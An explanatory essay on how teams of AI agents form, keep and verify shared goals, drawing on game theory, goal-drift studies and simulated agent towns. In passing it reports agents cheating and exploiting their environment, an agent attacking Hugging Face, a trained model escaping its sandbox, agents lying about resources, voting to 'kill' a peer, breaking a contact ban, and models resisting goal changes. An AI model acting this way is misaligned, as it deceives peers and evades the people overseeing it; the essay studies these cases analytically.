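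Later findings concern the cheating more than the cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviours involved. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also warns that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment.

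Anthropic tested part of this explanation with its own models. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, without Anthropic's usual safeguards, on 80 tasks it could pass by cheating. By the end of training, the model cheated in 40% of episodes. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it escaped from its closed-off environment in 11% of runs. This suggests that training can teach a model to go to great lengths to cheat, but it doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own run for others.

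Training may best explain why the agents shared so freely and followed each other's requests, but it doesn't rule out the other two readings. Habits from training can lead agents to pool what they know and to make and keep promises. On the functional reading, a commitment is still real if training made the agent likely to form it. The most plausible account is probably a mixture in which most agents joined to pass their own tasks, habits from training made them unusually generous, and a few small teams came to share a goal.

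An experimenter could try to separate these influences by rerunning the test with agents that know their own tasks are solvable. If the agents still took risks for others without anyone pressing them, neither hopelessness nor sycophancy would explain this well. But outsiders can't do this with the main model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the company deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted researchers' access. Outsiders could still test GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about one in twenty of the agents ran on it, and it may not have had the same training in collaboration.

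## What keeps a shared goal stable, and when should it change?

How long a shared goal lasts depends largely on what the agents expect of one another, even when they would all do best if everyone kept to it. For example, Agent 49903 proposed a risky experiment and let volunteers run it, then cancelled when its own turn came. If the volunteers had expected this, they might have refused too.

Game theorists study this with the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose the NGO's agent and the logistics agent have agreed to reopen the road to the cut-off valley. If both work on the road, each gets a payoff of 4. An agent that leaves to fly its own small loads gets 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that works on the road alone gets 0.

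Let p be the probability that the other agent stays. Staying is worth 4p on average and leaving is worth 3, so an agent should stay only if

4p > 3, or p > 0.75

Neither agent gains by leaving a partner who stays, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that is only 70% sure its partner will stay should still leave. One agent's doubt can also make the other leave. If the logistics agent learns that the NGO's agent is only 70% sure of it, it should expect the NGO's agent to leave, and so it should leave too. The project then collapses even though both agents still want the road open.

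Larger groups are more fragile if they need everyone. If the road takes all four relief agents, and each of the other three independently has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that all three stay is 0.9³, or about 73%, which is just below the threshold.

### Which conventions survive mistakes

Agents also make mistakes, and a few mistakes at once can change what the other agents should do. Suppose 20 agents meet in random pairs and play this game, each choosing the better action given how many of the others have been staying. If everyone stays, five agents must leave by mistake before leaving becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone has left, 15 agents must stay by mistake to bring the group back.

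If each of the 20 agents makes a mistake 5% of the time, at least five will make one in the same round about once every 390 rounds. At least 15 will do so about once every 2.7 quadrillion rounds. The group will therefore abandon the project fairly soon and practically never return to it, although everyone earned more while it lasted.

In 1993, two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* made this idea general. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob showed that continuing random changes drastically reduce the set of outcomes a population can settle on in the long run. In the economist Peyton Young's paper, agents know only some of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. As *Coalitional stochastic stability* explains, Young proved that when mistakes become very rare, the population spends almost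 all its time in a few of the possible conventions, which he called "stochastically stable".

In a two-option game like this one, the stable convention is the one that takes more mistakes to overturn, even if the other has a higher payoff. If the payoff for leaving were 1 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the common project would be the stable convention. If it were 2, the two options would be equally robust.

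These models assume that each agent makes mistakes independently. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that the results can be unrealistic when agents can act in coalitions. This matters for AI agents because they can usually talk to each other. Fifteen agents will almost never all return to a project by accident, but they can agree to return together.

### How repeated dealings and sanctions help

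If agents expect to work together again, trying the project costs less compared with what they might gain. Suppose the two agents will meet n times, and the NGO's agent thinks there is a probability p that its partner will stay as long as it does. Otherwise the partner will always leave. The NGO's agent can stay once and see what happens. With a reliable partner it gets 4 every time, and with an unreliable one it gets 0 once and 3 from then on. This beats leaving every time if

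4np + 3(n − 1)(1 − p) > 3n, or p > 3/(n + 3)

With one meeting the threshold is still 0.75, but with ten it is only about 0.23.

Sanctions reduce the payoff from leaving. If an agent has to pay a fine of 1.5 for leaving, that payoff falls to 1.5 and the threshold drops to 0.375. Any fine above 1 brings the threshold below one half, so the project also becomes the convention that better survives mistakes. But a fine stabilizes a shared goal whether or not the goal is good, so it would hold a cartel together just as well as a relief operation.

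### When an agent's own goal drifts

The stag hunt assumes that each agent's goals stay the same, but the goals of language-model agents sometimes change. Goal drift happens when the goals of an agent or group change gradually without anyone deciding to change them.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well four models kept to an assigned goal while managing a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter the agent could buy and sell stocks, and no stock served both goals. It also received news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These favoured the other goal but contained no order to adopt it.

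The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget an agent invested in the right stocks when it was under pressure. An agent that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2. When the prompt merely stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, while those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Messages pressuring the agent worked best when they appealed to its helpfulness, such as by mentioning pensioners who depended on the fund.

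In a second, harder test, agents had to pursue profits first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64, by which time its input exceeded 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). All the models did worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A relief agent would make the same kind of error if it kept hoarding fuel after the roads reopened.

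The length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own record, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

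### Drift that passes to a successor

In a team, an agent may also have to continue a pattern that another agent began. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters under the same kind of pressure.

The researchers then let these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly made it worse. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

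All the successors in this test inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggests that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may resist drift better. Still, a model that never drifts on its own can evidently start to drift when it inherits another model's files. PHASEONE10841's successor also worked from inherited notes.

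A team has to leave a new member enough notes to continue the work, but preferably without passing on the old member's bad habits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters who kept a growing record of their experiences, looked up relevant entries and regularly reflected on them. Without this memory system, they lost coherence within hours of simulated time.

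These experiments tested single agents with goals they had been given. In a group with a shared goal, one agent's drift does further damage by changing what the others expect of it. If the NGO's agent sees the logistics agent sending its trucks elsewhere, it may stop relying on the logistics agent, whether the cause was drift, a mistake or a decision.

### Societies that ran for two weeks

Emergence AI, a company that sells AI agent systems to businesses, has run longer experiments with whole groups. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which five simulated towns ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. The agents could use more than 120 tools, read real news and keep diaries, and they had to maintain their energy or die. Origo's *Elszabadult az MI* (2026) points out that they had their own tasks but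 no common goal.

All five towns started with the same constitution, which banned theft, violence and deception. Agents could change the rules by vote. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals and 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime rose throughout; agents shared elaborate stories with no basis in the town's records |
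| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone was dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Hardly any crime, but no votes and little coordination |
| Mixed | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

The Claude town comes closest to a stable common project, but 98% of its votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. Its agents also produced the most confirmed deception, so a group can obey its written bans and still give its members reason to doubt each other's reports. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, although records showed that it still had some.

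Some agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running the same model in single-model towns, which Akkil and colleagues call "normative drift". The percentages measure how often agents used tools for violence, theft or arson.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
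| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* repeats the company's statement that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues counted three violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions, which is weak evidence that the mixed town corrupted them. Grok agents changed much more, becoming more peaceful. Their neighbours may not have caused even that change, because the rates come from one run per town and the Grok town lasted only four days. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times with broadly similar results, but they present the comparison as an illustration and make no causal claim.

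### Stress and new language

The second experiment, Emergence World 2, came out in September 2026. It ran eight towns of ten agents each for 16 days, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company also staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one case, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. El Día's *Agentes de IA crean un lenguaje propio y complican el control humano* reports that agents in the Claude town kept trying to contact the outside world despite a ban.

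Agents in several towns also developed a language of their own. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* gives these examples:

- "name-first" meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it (1,065 uses in the Claude town);
- "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute (1,472 uses in the mixed town);
- "ledger remembers who" warned that no action would be forgotten (nearly 5,000 uses).

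Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Some of these phrases could help to keep a shared goal stable. An agent that expects others to remember if it leaves has more to lose by leaving, and a "cold read" can resolve a doubt before it spreads. But the language may also shut newcomers out. The share of messages the researchers couldn't understand reached about 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, but stayed mostly below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. A replacement agent might have similar trouble learning what the others had agreed on.

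Outsiders have checked only some of this. Emergence released the prompts and logs of the first experiment, so others can recount the votes and crimes. The second experiment had not been peer reviewed as of late September, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Tony Thorne, a slang expert at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. His comparison supports the claim that the language was strange, but doesn't show why it arose or whether it would arise again. Emergence also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its chief scientist, Satya Nitta, has used the first study to argue for a separate safety layer around agents.

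Written records can keep a group's customs going after its members are gone. In *TerraLingua*, another simulated world, agents with limited lifespans pursue their own goals and leave behind artefacts that later agents can find and build on. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that norms, ways of coordinating and inequalities of power arose from repeated interaction, and that some artefacts came to work like institutions. An AI system, the "AI Anthropologist", did much of the interpretation, which is a reason for caution about these labels. A text that survives its author also preserves only the wording of a goal, and later agents still have to decide whether to commit to it.

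### Telling drift from revision

A shared goal should sometimes change. The relief agents agreed to supply three districts first, but if an aftershock destroys a fourth, keeping to that agreement would be a mistake. Agents with a joint persistent goal must tell one another when it is achieved, impossible or pointless. That rule doesn't cover the aftershock, because the old goal is still possible and still has a point, even though a different one would be better.

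Drift and revision can look the same from outside, because in both cases the trucks go somewhere new. A change is a revision if those entitled to decide on it did so and the agents can point to their decision. If each agent sends one more truck to the fourth district because it saw the others do so, the goal has drifted, even if the result is better.

Agents that resist drift may also resist deliberate changes to their goals. Menon and colleagues also had agents pursue profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instruction to make cutting emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although both had withstood the emails and news stories in the earlier test. They may have stuck to their goal in that test partly because they were repeating what they had done before. The version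 of Claude that reasoned before answering usually switched.

The researchers changed the instruction silently and sent no message about it. An explicit announcement might have worked better, but they didn't test one.

### A rule for changing the goal

If the relief agents want to be able to revise their goal without losing confidence in one another, they need to settle the procedure before they need it. It might look like this:

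1. Any agent or principal may propose a change, with the exact new wording, the reason and the evidence.
2. The change passes only if every agent expressly accepts it within 12 hours. Until then, the old goal stands.
3. The agents may change routes, hubs and schedules themselves. All four principals must approve any change in whom the operation serves or in what it may spend.
4. An accepted change takes effect at a stated time, after every agent has acknowledged it.
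5. A new or replacement agent is bound once it and its principal have accepted the current wording. The others don't count on it before then.

The second clause is the most debatable. Requiring everyone's consent protects each principal, but it lets one government's agent block help for the fourth district. Under a majority rule, outvoted agents might leave, and the others would have to plan for that. A compromise is to let a majority change the goal and let outvoted agents withdraw after a notice period. This gives up Gilbert's rule that nobody may withdraw without the others' consent.

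How absent or silent agents are counted also matters. In Emergence World, a proposal passed if 70% of the eligible agents present at the town hall supported it. This took seven votes when all ten attended, but if only three came, those three could decide for everyone. Counting silence as refusal avoids that problem, and would also have stopped the agent in the Hugging Face incident that gave its peers 40 seconds to object. The evidence requirement is meant to prevent votes like the one in Emergence World 2, where agents acted on claims that none of them had checked.

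Principals need a say because an agent can't concede anything its principal hasn't authorised it to decide. But if principals have to approve every detail, the agents can't react to a closed runway, and the operation loses most of the benefit of using them. The third clause therefore separates the purpose from the means. It still gives no say to the people in the valley, who are nobody's principal, so the organisations might also let an outside body, such as a UN relief office, object.

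The fourth clause covers the change from one goal to the next. If only half the agents have switched, each agent has good reason to doubt that enough others will join it, and the chance of success can fall below the threshold for both goals. A common starting time removes most of this doubt. The agents could also keep the agreed wording in a record that software prevents anyone from editing without the required approvals. Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of control for dangerous actions, since software can block a forbidden step regardless of the agent's reasoning.

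In Emergence World, the survivors of the mixed town voted to create a new agent called Lux, passed a protocol for welcoming it, and published a letter about how its arrival would change everything. Lux never appeared, although the town hall had marked the proposal as implemented. If Lux had arrived, it would have found a role, a history and duties that it had no part in choosing. Under the fifth clause, it could have read these first and refused.

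A replacement agent needs slightly different treatment, because its principal is already committed. The inherited drift in the fund simulation suggests giving the agent the agreed wording first and asking it to restate the goal before it opens its predecessor's files. It could then use those files to learn which roads are open and how much fuel is left, and check its predecessor's recent decisions against the agreement before continuing them. Nobody seems to have tested this order, but the fund simulation would be an easy place to try it.

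## How can anyone check which goals a group of agents shares?

An agent can repeat an agreed goal word for word without pursuing it. To find out which goal it is pursuing, we have to look at what it does, but the same behavior can fit many different goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), pointed out that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does. Two quite different reward functions can also make the same actions optimal in every situation we happen to observe.

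Suppose the logistics agent keeps flying medicine to the cut-off valley. If it cares about need, a flight to the valley might be worth 10 to it and a flight to the capital 4. If it cares only about its firm's fees, the valley flight might be worth 3 and the capital flight 2. Either way it flies to the valley, so we could watch a hundred flights without learning which it cares about.

Even if we knew the exact reward of every agent in a group, we wouldn't know whether the agents relied on one another. For example, we can't tell drivers in a convoy from drivers who happen to be going the same way until a car breaks down and we see whether the others stop to help.

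It helps to watch agents in different circumstances, and the 2016 paper proposes letting the observer choose those circumstances. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which watching two agents that discount the future differently determines their reward, apart from a constant. But this assumes both agents have the same reward, which is what we want to check. We also need to know how an agent turns its goals into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how wrong a model of this can be before it leads to faulty conclusions. For example, if we assume an agent never makes mistakes, we may take a navigation error for a preference.

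### How much one observation should change our minds

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the logistics agent holds the group's goal of getting medicine to the valley. It then lends another agent a truck. We would expect this 90% of the time from an agent that holds the goal, and 80% of the time from one that doesn't, since lending trucks is also good for business. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it holds the goal is now

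(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

Now suppose that the agent instead gives up its most profitable contract to fly medicine to the valley. We would expect this 60% of the time from an agent with the goal and 5% of the time from one without it:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

Giving up the contract is much stronger evidence than the loan, because it is 12 times as likely if the agent holds the goal, while the loan is only 1.125 times as likely. It would take about 21 loans to raise the probability as much as giving up the contract does, and only if each loan were independent evidence. The loans aren't independent if the agent lends trucks out of habit, because the habit explains all of them. If the agent had refused to give up the contract, the probability that it holds the goal would have fallen to about 0.10.

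The result depends heavily on the 5%. If the client was about to cancel the contract anyway, the agent gave up very little, and we might expect the same act from 30% of agents without the goal. The probability that the agent has the goal then rises only to one in three. The same problem applies to the agents that risked their own runs in July 2026, since some of them thought they had already failed.

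We also can't infer the whole group's goals from one agent. If each of the four relief agents independently had a 75% chance of holding the goal, the chance that all four held it would be only about 32%. That chance could be much closer to 75% if they all ran on the same model.

### Tests in which the goals pull apart

Rather than wait for a costly act, an experimenter can create a situation in which the agent's own task and the group's aim require different things. Here is what we would expect from the logistics agent in three situations:

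| What the agent is after | Valley flights pay more | Capital flights pay more | It alone learns that medicine can no longer reach the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its firm's fees | Flies to the valley | Flies to the capital | Takes other work and says nothing |
| Medicine for the valley, in parallel with the others | Flies to the valley | Flies to the valley | Stops and may say nothing |
| Medicine for the valley, shared with the others | Flies to the valley | Flies to the valley | Stops and tells the others |

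Most ordinary observations are like the case where valley flights pay more, so we learn nothing from them about the agent's goals. Changing the fees shows whether the agent cares about more than money, and raising the capital's fee in steps shows how much money it will give up. Only the private discovery lets us tell a shared goal from a parallel one.

This last test needs a control, because language models often volunteer information out of general helpfulness. The experimenter could give the same news to copies of the model that never made an agreement with the others. If those copies also pass it on, the agent's message isn't evidence of a commitment.

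Such tests assume that the experimenter has guessed the group's aim correctly, that the agent can't tell it is in a test, and that it understands its options. If an agent flies to the capital because it misread the map, its choice doesn't show what it wants.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if we know only how a program behaves on test inputs, it could behave in any way on other inputs without our noticing. Testing can therefore deter bad behaviour only if the program can't tell real situations from tests.

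They also prove a more general result about games in which each player submits a program and learns something about the other's. If both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are the same as if they had learned nothing about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect. An agent gains nothing from inspecting its partner if the inspection wouldn't reveal a change in how the partner acts.

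Testers can make a test harder to recognise by hiding it in ordinary work. For example, the firm could actually pay more for capital flights for a day. But then an agent that fails the test would actually leave the valley without medicine.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

Researchers can also look for coordination in records of what agents did, without staging a conflict. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether the state of a group as a whole predicts the group's future better than the states of its members do separately.

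The test uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. The unit is the bit, the amount we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The score is

S = I(V(t); V(t + ℓ)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t + ℓ))

Here V(t) is some feature of the whole group at time t, Xₖ(t) is what agent k does at that time, and ℓ is how many steps ahead we predict. A positive score means that the group's state contains information about its future that we can't get by adding up the information from each agent separately.

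Suppose two agents each show a red or a green light, and V is whether the lights match. Half of all pairs match. The colours change at random, but whether a pair matches stays the same. Knowing whether the lights match now therefore gives us 1 bit of information about whether they will match next time, while knowing either agent's colour alone gives us 0 bits. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

Suppose that both agents always show the same colour and never change it, and that V is this colour. Either agent's light is enough to predict V, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten such agents, it is −9, so a group in perfect agreement can get a very low score.

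*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that explain this. Information is unique if only one agent provides it, redundant if several agents each provide it, and synergistic if we can get it only from the agents together. Synergy raises the score and redundancy lowers it.

Riedl tried the test on a guessing game. Ten agents built on GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps jumping back and forth across the target, so some have to adjust differently from others. V is the amount by which the group missed, and each Xₖ is how far an agent's guess was from an equal share of the target.

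Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three versions. In the first, agents got only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality traits and values. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

After corrections for chance, the typical score was above zero in all three versions. The evidence was weakest when agents had been told to think about one another (p = 0.02), although these groups looked most like teams on other measures. Their members had the most distinct roles, and this was the only version in which the combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error. The score may have been less clear here because these agents were also more closely aligned, which creates redundancy.

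The three versions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both complementary roles and a common direction.

The test doesn't seem able to diagnose a particular group. Only about 3.5% of groups scored significantly differently from shuffled versions of their own data at the 5% level, no more than we would expect by chance. The pattern became clear only when Riedl combined the results of hundreds of groups. An investigator with a single record of four relief agents would probably learn little from the test.

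An investigator also has to choose V in advance. Someone who measures delivery times could miss agents that are coordinating on prices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which parts to study, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. It also doesn't determine how much information is redundant. With two agents there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and no definition suits every case. The full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more variables, which is why Riedl used pairs and triplets for the finer analysis.

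A high score wouldn't show that agents had formed a goal, either. Riedl's agents all had the same goal because he set it in the rules. He also stresses that synergy can arise in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thinking.

### Scoring conflict across a population

If we already know what each agent wants, we can calculate how much their goals conflict. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, do this separately for each "problem area", because two agents may agree about one matter and clash over another. The score for an area is the average over all pairs of agents of

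c × √(w₁w₂)

where c is the probability that the two agents' goals are incompatible, and w₁ and w₂ are how much each agent cares about the area, from 0 to 1.

Kierans and colleagues give the example of a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. When the customer buys groceries, their goals are roughly compatible. When the customer buys household goods late at night, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the system aims for the highest possible bill. For household goods, they give the customer a weight of 0.6 and the system a weight of 1, with a conflict of 0.9 between them, so this pair contributes 0.9 × √0.6 ≈ 0.70.

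| Pair | Groceries: conflict | Groceries: contribution | Household goods: conflict | Household goods: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and system | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and system | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average | | **0.09** | | **0.42** |

The overall score is the average of the two areas, about 0.26. On its own, that average doesn't show that nearly all the conflict is over household goods.

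The score depends on whom we count. Three pricing agents that all want high prices have a score of 0, so an auditor who looks only at the agents would conclude that nothing is wrong. If we add three customers who want low prices, and everyone cares fully, 9 of the 15 pairs conflict and the score rises to 0.6.

The weights can also hide a problem. If an agent doesn't care at all about a forgotten district, its weight is 0, so every pair that includes the agent contributes 0 to the score, however much the people in the district care. The agent's indifference would then lower the score, even though it may be what endangers those people.

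Kierans and colleagues chose the conflicts and weights in the shopping example themselves, and they leave open how to learn an agent's goals. The score is therefore more useful for summarising what other methods have found than for discovering agents' goals. It also doesn't distinguish shared goals from parallel ones, because agents that want the same thing score 0 whether or not they are committed to one another.

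### Keeping a record of each goal

Investigators would have less to infer if agents recorded their goals as they formed them. In the relief operation, the entry for the fuel might look like this:

- **Goal:** keep at least 20 tonnes of fuel at the hub.
- **Origin:** the logistics agent proposed it on day 2, and the other three accepted.
- **Purpose:** medicine flights to the three worst-hit districts.
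- **Authorisation:** all four organisations, up to a fixed sum.
- **Priority:** below any flight that carries patients.
- **Complete when:** the road authority confirms that the roads have reopened.

With this entry, an auditor can see that an agent still buying fuel after the roads reopen has gone beyond the agreement. Without it, the agents could disagree about when the goal is complete. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* recommends giving agents common definitions of terms like "complete" and connecting those definitions to software that checks permissions and evidence before allowing an action.

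The survey also describes systems that could make records more reliable. MemTX separates tentative entries from confirmed ones and, if an agent withdraws a confirmed entry, repairs whatever depended on it. ActiveGraph keeps a full history of events, so investigators can replay a run or restart it from an earlier point. They could run a divergence test on a real group by restarting from the moment before a decision and changing one fact.

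A goal record contains only what somebody enters. The agents that wanted to fool their scorer in July 2026 probably wouldn't have entered that goal and asked for approval. Auditors might still uncover such a goal by looking for spending, messages or computer use that no entry explains. The survey proposes goal records but doesn't test them, so it's unclear how often agents would keep them accurately.

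### What messages and stated reasons add

Agents' messages and written reasoning can reveal what is hard to see from their actions. An agent may explain what it would do in a situation that hasn't come up, or mention a promise to another agent. Without the agents' reasoning, investigators of the July incident could hardly have told whether an agent attacked Hugging Face to get information about the scorer or to return a favour.

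But an agent's explanation may not give the cause of what it did. Claude models that favoured agents labelled as Claude usually cited efficiency, not the label. In Riedl's guessing game, an agent with a persona justified a guess by its experience, "whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers", though it had never corralled cattle.

We can treat an agent's stated reason like any other observation. Suppose the logistics agent writes that it is flying to the valley for the sake of the group. If 70% of agents with the group's goal would write this, and 50% of agents without it, our 20% estimate that it has the goal rises only to about 26%. An embarrassing reason, like the Rust agent's admission that its proposed tournament was self-serving, is stronger evidence because an agent that wanted to look good would have left it out.

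Agents' language can also change while they work together, as it did in the simulated towns. A glossary can help, but a phrase may mean something different a week after the auditor wrote it down. The auditor could ask an AI model to translate, but would then have to check the translator, especially if it is related to the agents.

Reading what agents write is probably most useful for forming hypotheses about their shared goals. If several agents write that they are saving fuel for one another, an experimenter can check whether they still do so when it puts them at a disadvantage. Developers should be careful about punishing agents for what they write, since the agents might learn to write something else without changing their behavior.

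### How agents could check one another

Agents also need to know whom they can rely on. Some agents in the July incident signed their messages, but a signature shows only that the sender has a particular secret key and that nobody has altered the message. It doesn't show what the sender's goals are. If the logistics firm replaces the model behind its agent, the new model can sign with the old key even if its goals are different.

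*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a much stronger kind of check. Two people each submit a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both people submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

In the prisoner's dilemma from the contracts example, both programs then cooperate and each player gets −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a "program equilibrium", although each player would do better by defecting in the ordinary game. (*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to papers from 1984 and 1988.)

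Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself even if all the others tried to hurt it. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, one program could defect half the time while the other always cooperates. On average the first player gets −0.5 and the second gets −2, which is what the second would get if both defected. The second player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the first would then always defect. So agents that can read each other's code may keep to an unfair deal as reliably as to a fair one.

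Requiring identical programs is also impractical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that under this requirement, an agent written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other even if they follow the same rule.

A program can avoid this by looking for a proof of what the other program will do. "DupocBot", short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When it meets a copy of itself, this looks circular, because each copy would cooperate only after proving that the other will.

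Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this. By this theorem, if we can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then we can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If this has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. We can turn this reasoning into a proof, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Both copies find the proof and cooperate, as long as they can search for long enough.

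Duclaux and colleagues show that DupocBot defects against "CupodBot", which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so in their proof system the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff. An AI agent could be exploited in the same way if it trusts a partner merely because a search for bad intentions found nothing.

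None of this carries over directly to neural networks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Feeding them all into a second network would take far too much computation, and different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) says it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

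Comparing the numbers wouldn't be enough for language-model agents anyway. The three Claude agents that sabotaged one another ran on the same model but had different instructions. A useful comparison would also have to cover each agent's prompt, memory and tools, which can change within minutes.

Lin and colleagues instead have language models write their strategies as ordinary, readable code. A model reads its partner's code, writes a program in response, and improves that program using the game's score and the results of tests that check whether it runs properly. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents similarly submit Python programs that read and respond to each other's code.

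These programs are easier to check than the models that write them, but a model reads code only approximately, so misleading names or comments might lead it to misjudge what the code does. The check also covers only the submitted program, so an agent that can replace its program later, or act outside it, has made only a weak commitment.

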